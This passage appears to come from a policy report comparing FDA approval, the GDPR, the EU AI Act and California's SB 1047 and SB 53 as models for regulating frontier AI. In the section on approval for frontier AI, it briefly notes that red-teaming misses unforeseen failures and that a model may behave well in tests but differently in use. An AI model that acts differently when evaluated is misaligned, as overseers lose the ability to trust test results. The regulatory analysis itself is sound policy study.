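Faster reviews bring good drugs to patients sooner but may also let through more bad ones. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 life-years, a figure they called an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the faster system caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. They put the net gain to companies and patients at $14 billion to $31 billion.

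The upper bound relies on reports of side effects that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004, shows how much this can matter. David Graham and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in 2005, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks serious enough to need hospital treatment, and that 44% of them were fatal. Even the lower figure implies almost 39,000 deaths. If each person who died lost about 16 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 life-years, about twice the highest estimate of what all the faster reviews saved.

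That calculation doesn't settle the matter either. An FDA official dismissed Graham's numbers because they came from a model with many assumptions, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If the old system would also have approved it, the user fees didn't cause the harm. But the case for faster review can evidently depend on one mistake with one very popular product, and an average over many approvals may hide that.

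User fees may be more reliable than Liscow's bargain on environmental review, because the money for reviewers comes with the applications and depends less on the annual budget. The drawback is that the regulated companies pay the regulator. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies, which gives them leverage over it.

### What happened when the FDA loosened device rules

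Medical devices are a better comparison than drugs because the FDA sorts them into three classes and sometimes moves a type of device to a lower one. Class III, the riskiest, generally requires clinical evidence and FDA approval before sale. One survey of mostly young companies put the average cost at $75 million. For Class II, a company usually only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which costs about $24 million and takes ten months. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register.

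In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers (2025) studied what happened to device types that the FDA moved down a class. The FDA moved twelve types, including soft contact lenses for daily wear, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It moved a larger group, including simple products such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998.

Rogers compared the change in each reclassified type of device with the change in similar types that were not reclassified in the same years. If patents for a reclassified device rose by 15 a year and patents for similar devices rose by 3, he would attribute the difference of 12 to the new rules. He used three comparison groups: devices with a similar record beforehand, devices for similar illnesses, and devices that the FDA reclassified only later. The reclassified and comparison types had followed similar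 trends before the change. The timing of reclassification also seems to have had little to do with new inventions. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change for contact lenses, largely because the data it needed were in companies' confidential files.

The table shows Rogers's preferred estimates, which use the devices with a similar record. All the figures except prices are yearly averages for one type of device.

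| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 before, then up 11.6 | 16.5 before, then up 10.4 (not statistically significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 1.0 before, then up 3.0 | No data, since companies need not submit them |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 before, then up 6.4 | 7.5 before, then up 5.4 |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down about 27% |
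| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 before, then up 3.0 | 0.14 before, then down 1.8 |

Moving device types from Class III to Class II greatly increased competition. Before the change, a company with no previous FDA submissions entered a given device type about once every 14 years, and afterward about once every two. Inventions also seem to have improved, since other patents cited the new ones more often and investors valued them more highly. Companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. The smallest companies also increased their patenting the most. This is some of the best evidence that approval costs burden newcomers more than established companies.

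The patent numbers should be treated with some caution because Rogers found the patents by keyword search, which also picked up related products such as drugs. When he kept only patents that an AI model classified as describing devices, the gain for devices moved from Class III to Class II was about a third smaller, though still large.

Prices fell only after devices moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but his estimate is in logarithms, and a fall of 0.32 on that scale is about 27%. The estimate uses only the 15 device types that he could link, with an AI model, to outpatient procedures in insurance records. When he used links made by professional medical coders instead, the fall was about 13%.

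Safety is the most disputed part. Rogers writes in his summary that severe injuries did not increase. But for devices moved from Class III to Class II, his preferred comparison shows a statistically significant rise in hospitalizations and a less certain rise in deaths. The other two comparisons show similar increases in hospitalizations, but these are too noisy to rule out chance. Safety may have worsened somewhat in this group, though greater use of the devices could explain part of the increases, since the counts don't adjust for the number of patients.

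Rogers reports that injuries fell sharply when devices moved from Class II to Class I. The estimated drop of 1.8 hospitalizations a year, for a device type that had only 0.14, is relative to comparison devices, for which reports rose much faster. Matthew Fiedler gave a reason to distrust this result in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Brookings Institution slides on an earlier version of the study. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's injury database in 1996, just as the agency was reclassifying many devices. If the new reports affected the two groups differently, the estimate partly measures a change in reporting.

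Rogers has since added several checks. Reports from sources other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect in the same way, also fell. Recalls fell by about half compared with similar devices, starting about seven years after the change. But the recall data begin in 2000, so he can't check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before reclassification.

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of Class II devices a defense against many injury claims, which they lost when their products moved to Class I. Large companies improved safety more than small ones, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 more device types to Class I. Their makers had mostly lost the legal defense already, so the reform removed the review without increasing liability. Rogers finds no significant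 change in injuries or recalls, while the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. This is probably his clearest evidence that some reviews add delay without adding safety, because the 2015 reform came long after the reporting change that worried Fiedler.

Rogers's results cover established devices that the FDA had judged suitable for lighter rules. Fiedler doubts that they would hold for other Class III devices, which have very different risks. He also thinks the overall benefit is unclear, because patents were easier to value in the study than changes in health. Rogers finds that lighter rules worked better for older products. He estimates that serious injuries fell as a share of all reported problems only for device types that had been in use for more than about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class II to I). Performance standards often replaced the stricter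 review, and courts could still award damages. A frontier model, by contrast, is a new product whose makers are still discovering how it can fail. Rogers's study therefore supports relaxing a rule as evidence builds up, but is little help in deciding whether to have one at the beginning.

### Would approval work for frontier AI?

Proposals for an "FDA for AI", which were disputed again in 2026, usually don't specify which of the FDA's powers they mean. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. A regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results for its decision. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator demands stronger evidence than the company would demand of itself, an incentive that a reporting law without a veto lacks.

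They then ask whether the conditions that make approval work for drugs also hold for frontier AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, so results from thousands of patients are all evidence about one product. Developers and customers keep changing an AI model after release, by training it further or connecting it to new software, and the changes can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. If every update counted, companies would constantly be waiting for approval, but if few did, the model in use might differ from the one approved.

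Measuring risk is harder still. Drug regulators have a list of known harms, such as liver damage, that they can test for and assign probabilities to. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and it mainly finds the failures they think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests of financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well in tests but differently in use.

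A veto over sales might also come too late for AI. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it stays off the market, but thieves could copy an AI model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run, or for operating a large data center where developers train and store such models. Under the second option, a data center could need safety approval as well as building permits.

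Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that few companies can do it, and the owners of large data centers can notice when somebody tries. A regulator could therefore probably find the developers it needs to watch, as long as training stays expensive and other countries have similar rules. Inspecting those developers would take many more people than governments now have. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no AI regulator has a comparable staff.

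Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval of AI may not exist yet, and that governments could create some of them. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, starting with the 1906 law, which gave the government no veto over ordinary drugs. Registration, reporting and better tests could similarly prepare the way for an AI regulator. Carpenter and Ezell also recognize that learning gradually is dangerous, because the worst accident could happen while regulators are still learning.

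The AI Now Institute agrees that a veto fits finished applications better than general-purpose models. A regulator can test whether a product reads scans correctly, and the FDA already reviews medical devices that contain AI. But nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. For those models, AI Now would at least require documentation, including a record of the training data, so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

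AI Now's main argument is that approval requirements produce evidence. Before the FDA required trials, drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked, and much of what doctors know about drugs exists because companies needed it to enter the market. AI Now thinks a similar rule would push AI companies to measure what their systems do. It would also require them to demonstrate benefits, since a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits that nobody has demonstrated.

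Companies have the strongest reason to produce this evidence while waiting for permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

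## European data protection and AI rules

European Union lawmakers expected their privacy and AI rules to create trust, and trust to lead people to use the technology. In the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they justified strict rules by the need for "the trust that will allow the digital economy to develop". One purpose of the AI Act, passed in 2024, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to its first article.

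Most of the AI Act is too new to test this, but the GDPR has applied since May 25, 2018, and economists have studied it heavily.

### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR covers almost any information about a person, including the identifiers that websites store in browsers. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to use this data. It must collect no more than it needs, protect what it holds and report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. The GDPR does not require a regulator to approve a product before it goes on sale, so it is closer to California's frontier AI law than to the FDA's approval system.

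Researchers have trouble finding businesses that the law did not affect. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, gives the example of a Canadian online shop that must comply because it ships to Europe. Many global companies also applied the European standard everywhere. Comparing European and American firms can therefore miss part of the law's effect.

### Websites and their vendors

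Most websites rely on outside technology vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. They visited the sites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, so they saw what European users would see.

One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors, and three quarters of the drop had come within two days of the deadline. The sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially Google and Facebook, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Advertising changed the most, with 24% fewer vendors and a 25% rise in concentration.

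By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration were back to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, vendor use was still about 6% lower than before and concentration 6% higher. Johnson and colleagues trust the first week's figures most, because vendor use had been growing for years and the rebound may partly reflect that growth. Weak enforcement is another likely reason for the rebound, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

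This effect favors incumbents in a different way from the fixed costs that Frazier describes. A website that is responsible for its vendors' behavior may prefer a well-known vendor, however much a small one spends on compliance. Banks and hospitals could behave similarly when they choose AI suppliers. But there is little European evidence of a lasting shift outside advertising. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of many studies, concludes that small firms are falling further behind, but it relies partly on the 17% figure, an effect that faded within months.

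Johnson's review lists six studies in which the law hurt smaller firms disproportionately. In one survey it cites, 74% of small and mid-sized organizations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance. In a yearly survey of German firms, however, larger firms were more likely to report that data protection rules hampered their innovation.

### A lost generation of apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest estimate of harm, based on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

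The apps that disappeared made up only about 3% of total use, so their loss mattered little. The missing new apps probably mattered more. Developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed, so the law stopped good apps as well as bad ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. From these figures, Janßen and colleagues calculate that users will eventually lose about 32% of the value they get from apps.

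Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the disappearance of apps. Google began its first large removal of outdated apps around that time, and it also removed apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. More than a month before the GDPR took effect, the number of apps in the Play Store fell by more than 116,000 in a single day. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop in 2018.

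The reply is convincing about the apps that disappeared. Janßen and colleagues found that 42% of apps by EU developers left within a year, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. They interpret this as a sign that the GDPR affected apps worldwide, but a worldwide cleanup by Google would produce the same pattern. They also found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave, which fits both explanations.

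Entry to Apple's store also dropped by about half, so Google's cleanup explains less of the fall in new apps. The fall began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the app market had matured. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. These answers suggest that the GDPR did reduce the number of apps, though probably by less than the headline numbers.

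### Investment in start-ups

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. Investment had followed similar trends in both places before the EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. First-round deals, which get new companies started, fell by about 18%.

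Investors from outside the EU retreated the most. The table shows the declines relative to the United States.

| Investor's home | Fall in number of deals | Fall in money per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22% | 42% |
| Another EU country | 16% | 36% |
| Same country as the company | 12% | 28% |

The comparison exaggerates the damage if investors moved money from Europe to America. Suppose European deals fell from 100 to 90 and American deals rose from 100 to 110 because ten deals moved. The measured gap would be 20, although Europe lost only 10. The comparison would also attribute to the GDPR the harm from any other event that hurt European start-ups after May 2018. But the losses were larger for young companies and for those that depend on personal data, as one would expect if the law were responsible.

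The GDPR was supposed to give Europe one clear set of rules, yet the investors who knew European institutions least pulled back most. This is evidence against the idea that a new statute quickly reduces legal uncertainty. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors better understood how regulators would enforce the GDPR. A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors also became less likely to lead a deal or invest alone, so European companies lost some investor guidance as well as money.

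Jia and colleagues conclude that a country regulating by itself may do best with lax rules, which attract investment, even if everyone would be better off with strict rules everywhere.

### Did trust rise?

Both sides have cited surveys about trust. A year after the GDPR took effect, ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank that often criticizes technology regulation, reported that European trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade. The same year, TrustArc, which sells privacy compliance services, reported that 36% of adults trusted companies with their data more than before, according to Help Net Security's *How many adults trust companies with their personal data?* Neither survey can separate the law's effect from that of other events, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, which broke two months before the law took effect.

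In a better test in Germany, researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly around the date the GDPR took effect and, in an experiment, gave some of them information about the law. Neither method showed that the GDPR had raised trust in organizations that collect data. Johnson describes yearly surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 that also found no increase in the students' sense of control over their data.

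People do not seem to have used online services more, either. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 companies and found that recorded page views and website revenue from EU users fell by 12%. Much of the fall could be missing data, since software no longer counts visitors who refuse tracking, but the study estimates a real decline of at least 0.5%. Other estimates for European web traffic range from almost no change to a 15% drop, and Johnson's review cites none that found an increase.

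One reason may be that users cannot see whether a company complies. A doctor knows that the FDA has approved a drug, but websites show visitors much the same consent banner whether or not they handle data carefully. The GDPR therefore does little about the lemons problem. Regulators also had limited means to make the law credible. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed.

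The law did bring some companies better data. In a field experiment, a large European telecommunications firm emailed some customers to ask for consent and delayed the email to others. The firm could market to more of the customers in the first group and earned more revenue from them. On travel websites, the users who still agreed to share data had longer browsing histories, which made their behavior easier to predict. These gains came from asking for consent well, and they could be large for a single firm. Across companies, one accounting study found that better internal information made firms more efficient but that compliance costs outweighed the gain.

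### Counting the privacy benefits

Most of this research measures what the GDPR cost companies, and few studies put a value on privacy. Janßen and colleagues roughly estimated that value. The average number of sensitive permissions per app, such as access to location or contacts, fell from 1.42 to 1.32. They multiplied that reduction by 45 apps per person and by earlier estimates that each permission costs a user $0.25 to $2.50 a year. This gives a gain of $1.13 to $11.25 per user per year, compared with a loss of $28.74 from missing apps.

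The margin is less certain than it looks. The $28.74 estimate assumes that developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. When Janßen and colleagues allowed for a little foresight, the loss of value fell from 32% to 17.5%, which would lower the estimate to about $16 a year. They also have little confidence in the dollar amounts. Permissions are also only one part of privacy. In a survey before the law took effect, Polish students valued four of its rights at €6.50 a month in total, or €78 a year. That figure covers far more than apps, and the students did not have to pay the amounts they stated.

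*Cybersecurity* (2025), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, estimates a benefit of the GDPR that most studies leave out. It calculates that the duty to tell people when their data has leaked, so that they can protect themselves, prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft in the EU. That is between €1.30 and €3.10 for each of about 450 million residents, though CNIL estimates that companies receive 82% of the benefit. The estimate covers only this duty. CNIL enforces the law and has an interest in showing that it works, but its complaint that economists mainly count costs is fair.

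The GDPR may have been worth having even if it reduced the use of digital services. The EU's claim that rules increase uptake does not hold for the GDPR, at least in its first few years.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Unlike California's frontier law, it covers ordinary uses of AI as well as the most capable models. The table lists the main categories.

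| Category | Example | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Scoring people by their social behavior | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Software that screens job applicants | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight | December 2027, originally August 2026 |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | A safety component in an elevator | Similar duties, alongside existing product rules | August 2028, originally August 2027 |
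| AI that people might mistake for a person | Customer service chatbots | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The most capable of these models | Also testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | August 2025 |

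The EU AI Act adds almost no new duties for most other AI systems, such as spam filters. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. For most high-risk uses, the company checks its own compliance, so even the high-risk rules mostly do not require prior approval.

The Act also includes measures to limit the burden on small companies. In a "regulatory sandbox", a developer tests a system under a regulator's supervision before release. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulator advises on what the law requires and can stop a dangerous test, while companies that follow the agreed plan avoid fines. Spain opened the first sandbox, and the original Act required every member state to have one by August 2026. Small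 companies get priority access and simpler paperwork, and their maximum fines are lower. For a banned use, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger, while the limit for a small company is whichever is smaller. A small company with revenue of €10 million therefore risks at most €700,000.

Eguiluz and colleagues defend the Act with a dilemma described by the British scholar David Collingridge: a government can easily change a technology early on, when it doesn't yet know which harms to prevent, but by the time it knows, the technology is hard to change. This is the best reply to Frazier's advice to wait for proven harms. They also argue that the Act gives companies legal certainty and gives consumers a reason to trust those companies, but they support this with analogies, such as the huge fall in fatal air crashes since 1959, rather than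 evidence about AI companies.

### The delay

The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The delay came through its Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The AI Now Institute had described a shift toward looser rules in 2025, when the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI and officials looked for ways to soften laws they could not easily repeal.

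The amendment took effect six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Companies had therefore spent months preparing for a deadline that might not hold, and the most diligent had spent the most. A delay can still be sensible, because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, but changing the deadline so close to the date hardly gave companies legal certainty.

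General-purpose models have a somewhat clearer path to compliance. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, and OpenAI asked California to recognize European compliance. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

### Launches, costs and adoption so far

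Europeans have waited longer for some AI products, but the best-known delays came from laws other than the AI Act. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, about two months after its wide release elsewhere, because the Irish data protection regulator had raised questions. Meta paused its assistant in 2024 after the same regulator objected to its use of Europeans' posts for training, and launched a reduced version in March 2025. Apple held back its AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. All three companies eventually launched, so the main drawback was delay.

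Fines based on worldwide revenue may make such delays more likely. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than those with many, probably because they risked a similar fine for much less European business. The AI Act also bases its fines on worldwide revenue, so a company that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe has less reason to hurry there than one that earns half.

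The official figures for compliance costs are forecasts. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. Companies will not pay most of these costs until the duties start, and the cost per sale will be higher for systems with few customers.

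AI adoption has still grown quickly. Among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. A strict law on the books did not stop businesses from adopting AI, but the growth is not evidence that the Act helped, since AI improved greatly in those years and the high-risk duties had not begun.

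In 2024, about 28% of Danish businesses used AI, compared with 3% in Romania, though the AI Act and the GDPR apply in both countries. Across the EU, large companies were nearly four times as likely to use AI as small ones. Skills, income and company size are more plausible explanations for these gaps than regulation.

Europe's lag in building AI has causes besides these rules. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, listed many in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. American start-ups received 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups and EU ones 6%, a gap far larger than the 26% drop in deals that Jia and colleagues attribute to the GDPR. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Draghi also blamed the EU's digital rules.

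Expensive electricity hurts the companies that train models and run data centers much more than the businesses that use AI, since a Romanian firm, for example, can subscribe to a model running in Virginia. Faster permits for power plants and grid connections could help Europe host more data centers, but would probably do little for the Romanian firm.

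## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California's legislature focused on the few companies that train the most capable models, while the EU wrote rules for AI of every kind. California's two main bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who is better known for making housing easier to build. Few American politicians have pursued both permitting reform and AI safety regulation as persistently.

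### Wiener's two agendas

Wiener spent most of a decade trying to stop cities from blocking apartment buildings near public transit. His first attempt, in 2018, failed badly. A later version, SB 79, passed the state senate by a single vote in September 2025, according to a profile in Mother Jones. The legislature passed SB 53, his AI safety bill, the same month.

Wiener discussed both permitting and AI safety in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview. On permitting, he complained that California erects "unnecessary obstacles just because", and called it humiliating that Texas and Florida produce more clean energy. On AI, he said that the heads of the leading companies had promised Congress, the White House and a summit in Seoul to test their models for safety. He wanted to write those promises into law.

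Wiener's reasons for each agenda suggest how the two fit together, though he did not explain this himself. He thinks the procedures that block housing do little good and shut out people who need homes. An AI disaster, by contrast, could hurt people who had no say in how a company built its model. He also thinks most people want AI to advance and want protection from it, and that lawmakers waited too long to deal with social media and data privacy.

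The two laws Scott Wiener got passed in 2025 are also compatible in form, because SB 79 removes much of a city's power to refuse a building and SB 53 doesn't let any official refuse an AI model. SB 1047 fits less well, since it would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk", a phrase that leaves a lot to argue about in court.

Tech donors had supported Wiener since his early campaigns, and he told his interviewers that the fight over SB 1047 was "exceptionally painful" and lost him supporters. An AI safety bill can therefore drive away some of the allies a permitting reformer needs. SB 79 still passed a year later, but by a margin of one vote, so the loss of supporters might have defeated it.

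### SB 1047 and SB 53, duty by duty

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the text of SB 53 on AGORA.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train | More than 10^26 operations |
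| Developers with the heaviest duties | All developers of those models | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it before training, publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the rest | Publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes a report |
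| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general could seek damages and court orders | None added |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Identify customers who could train a covered model, and be able to cut them off | No duty |

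SB 1047 was stricter on almost every point, but it was not approval regulation, because developers would have judged their own models. The attorney general could have sued a developer that judged badly. "Critical harm" meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or crime, or comparably grave harm. Fines based on training cost would have applied only when a violation hurt people or property or threatened public safety. For a model that cost $100 million to train, they would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for the next.

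The cloud rule is the closest either bill came to addressing data centers. It would have covered computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, and Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Indiana site is about 16 times that. Cluster owners would have had to find out who their large customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model, much as Egan and Heim propose for the whole country. SB 53 omitted the rule.

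SB 53 also lost its audit requirement before it passed. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators.

Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law that "didn't fly" and SB 53 as a transparency law. He also told his interviewers that a company without a safety policy only has to admit it, but SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. He said that smaller developers must disclose a summary of their safety policy, but the statute requires only basic facts from them, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions.

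### The fight over SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because they feared it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Venture capitalists, trade groups and several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

One objection concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill's "kill switch" would ruin the people who build on them, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Wiener amended the bill in response so that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. But a developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent anyone from modifying its model to cause a catastrophe, which is hard to promise after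 releasing the weights. The bill would probably have discouraged some open releases of the largest models.

Others called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to keep out competitors. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which strongly supported the bill, replied that three of the biggest companies were fighting it. Their opposition shows that they didn't expect to gain from the bill overall. The better reply is that the $100 million threshold exempted almost every company small enough to need protection.

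Supporters also pointed to public opinion. According to the blog, Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll that both sides worded together. Wiener remembers support "pushing 80%". Neither figure should count for much, because most respondents had probably never thought about the bill. Frazier compared such polls to asking people whether quasars will end the world.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by votes of 29–9 in the Senate and 49–15 in the Assembly. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and so would have applied strict standards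 to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

Supporters found this hard to take seriously. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that nobody in the debate had asked for rules on small models, and that opponents had demanded the opposite. The blog blamed the veto on Newsom's wealthy tech allies but could not prove this. One of the bill's sponsors warned, in a statement published by Scott Wiener's office, that catastrophic threats might arrive quickly.

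Newsom's later choices weaken his stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds no duties for small, specialized models. It changed what developers above the threshold must do. A crude threshold does less harm when developers who cross it must publish documents than when they face possible liability for a disaster.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts that included Li. The group's report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", and Wiener built SB 53 on that report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer and colleagues, presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Producing evidence this way is one answer to Collingridge's dilemma about regulating a technology too early or too late.

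### A "CEQA for AI innovation"?

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane urged the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need secret information and national security expertise. He also asked California to exempt smaller developers, so that it would not inadvertently create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation".

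OpenAI's accompanying post (2025) compares the risk to CEQA's unforeseen effect on housing construction. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies saw SB 53, though modest, as the start of a slippery slope.

The comparison is easy to check, because CEQA's power to delay comes from a few specific features.

| Feature | CEQA | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
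|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Neighbors and many others | Attorney general, plus employees over retaliation | Attorney general, plus employees over retaliation |
| What needs permission | Any project that needs a discretionary government permit | Nothing, but some releases would be illegal | Nothing |
| Who escapes | Projects in exempt categories, now including much urban housing | Anyone below the computing and cost thresholds | Anyone below the computing threshold; lighter duties below $500 million in revenue |
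| When the duty is complete | When a court accepts the study | When the developer has taken "reasonable care" | When the developer has published the listed items and follows its own plan |

SB 53 shares almost none of the features that made CEQA slow. A rival company or a worried neighbor cannot use it to delay a model. An employee can ask a court to stop a company from retaliating against a whistleblower, but that does not affect the product. Under the section on penalties, even the attorney general can seek only a fine. The developer also knows in advance what its report must contain, so it has no reason to pad it with every conceivable harm, as agencies do with environmental studies.

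SB 1047 resembled CEQA more. Its "reasonable care" standard did not make clear how much testing was enough, so a cautious company might have kept testing long after it stopped learning anything. The attorney general could also have asked a court to block a release. But only the attorney general, an elected official with other duties, would have decided whether to sue.

OpenAI's warning about unintended effects deserves more weight as a prediction, because the *Friends of Mammoth* ruling greatly widened CEQA's reach. A court could hardly turn SB 53 into a licensing law in the same way, because the statute lists its duties and limits who can enforce them. But the legislature could add duties at any time, and more easily with a law already in place.

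OpenAI got part of what it asked for. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports as meeting the state's requirement, but signing the EU's code does not count. The law also overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025.

### Too much paperwork, or too little else

Anthropic supported SB 53. According to Albergotti, the company said the bill would formalize what it and other developers already did, which suggests that compliance would require little change from Anthropic. The company also said that without the bill, it and other developers might be tempted to put growth ahead of safety. This resembles Laufer and colleagues' result that a legal requirement can make a promise credible. Both reasons may be true, and a company that already publishes detailed safety reports also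 has an obvious interest in making its rivals publish them.

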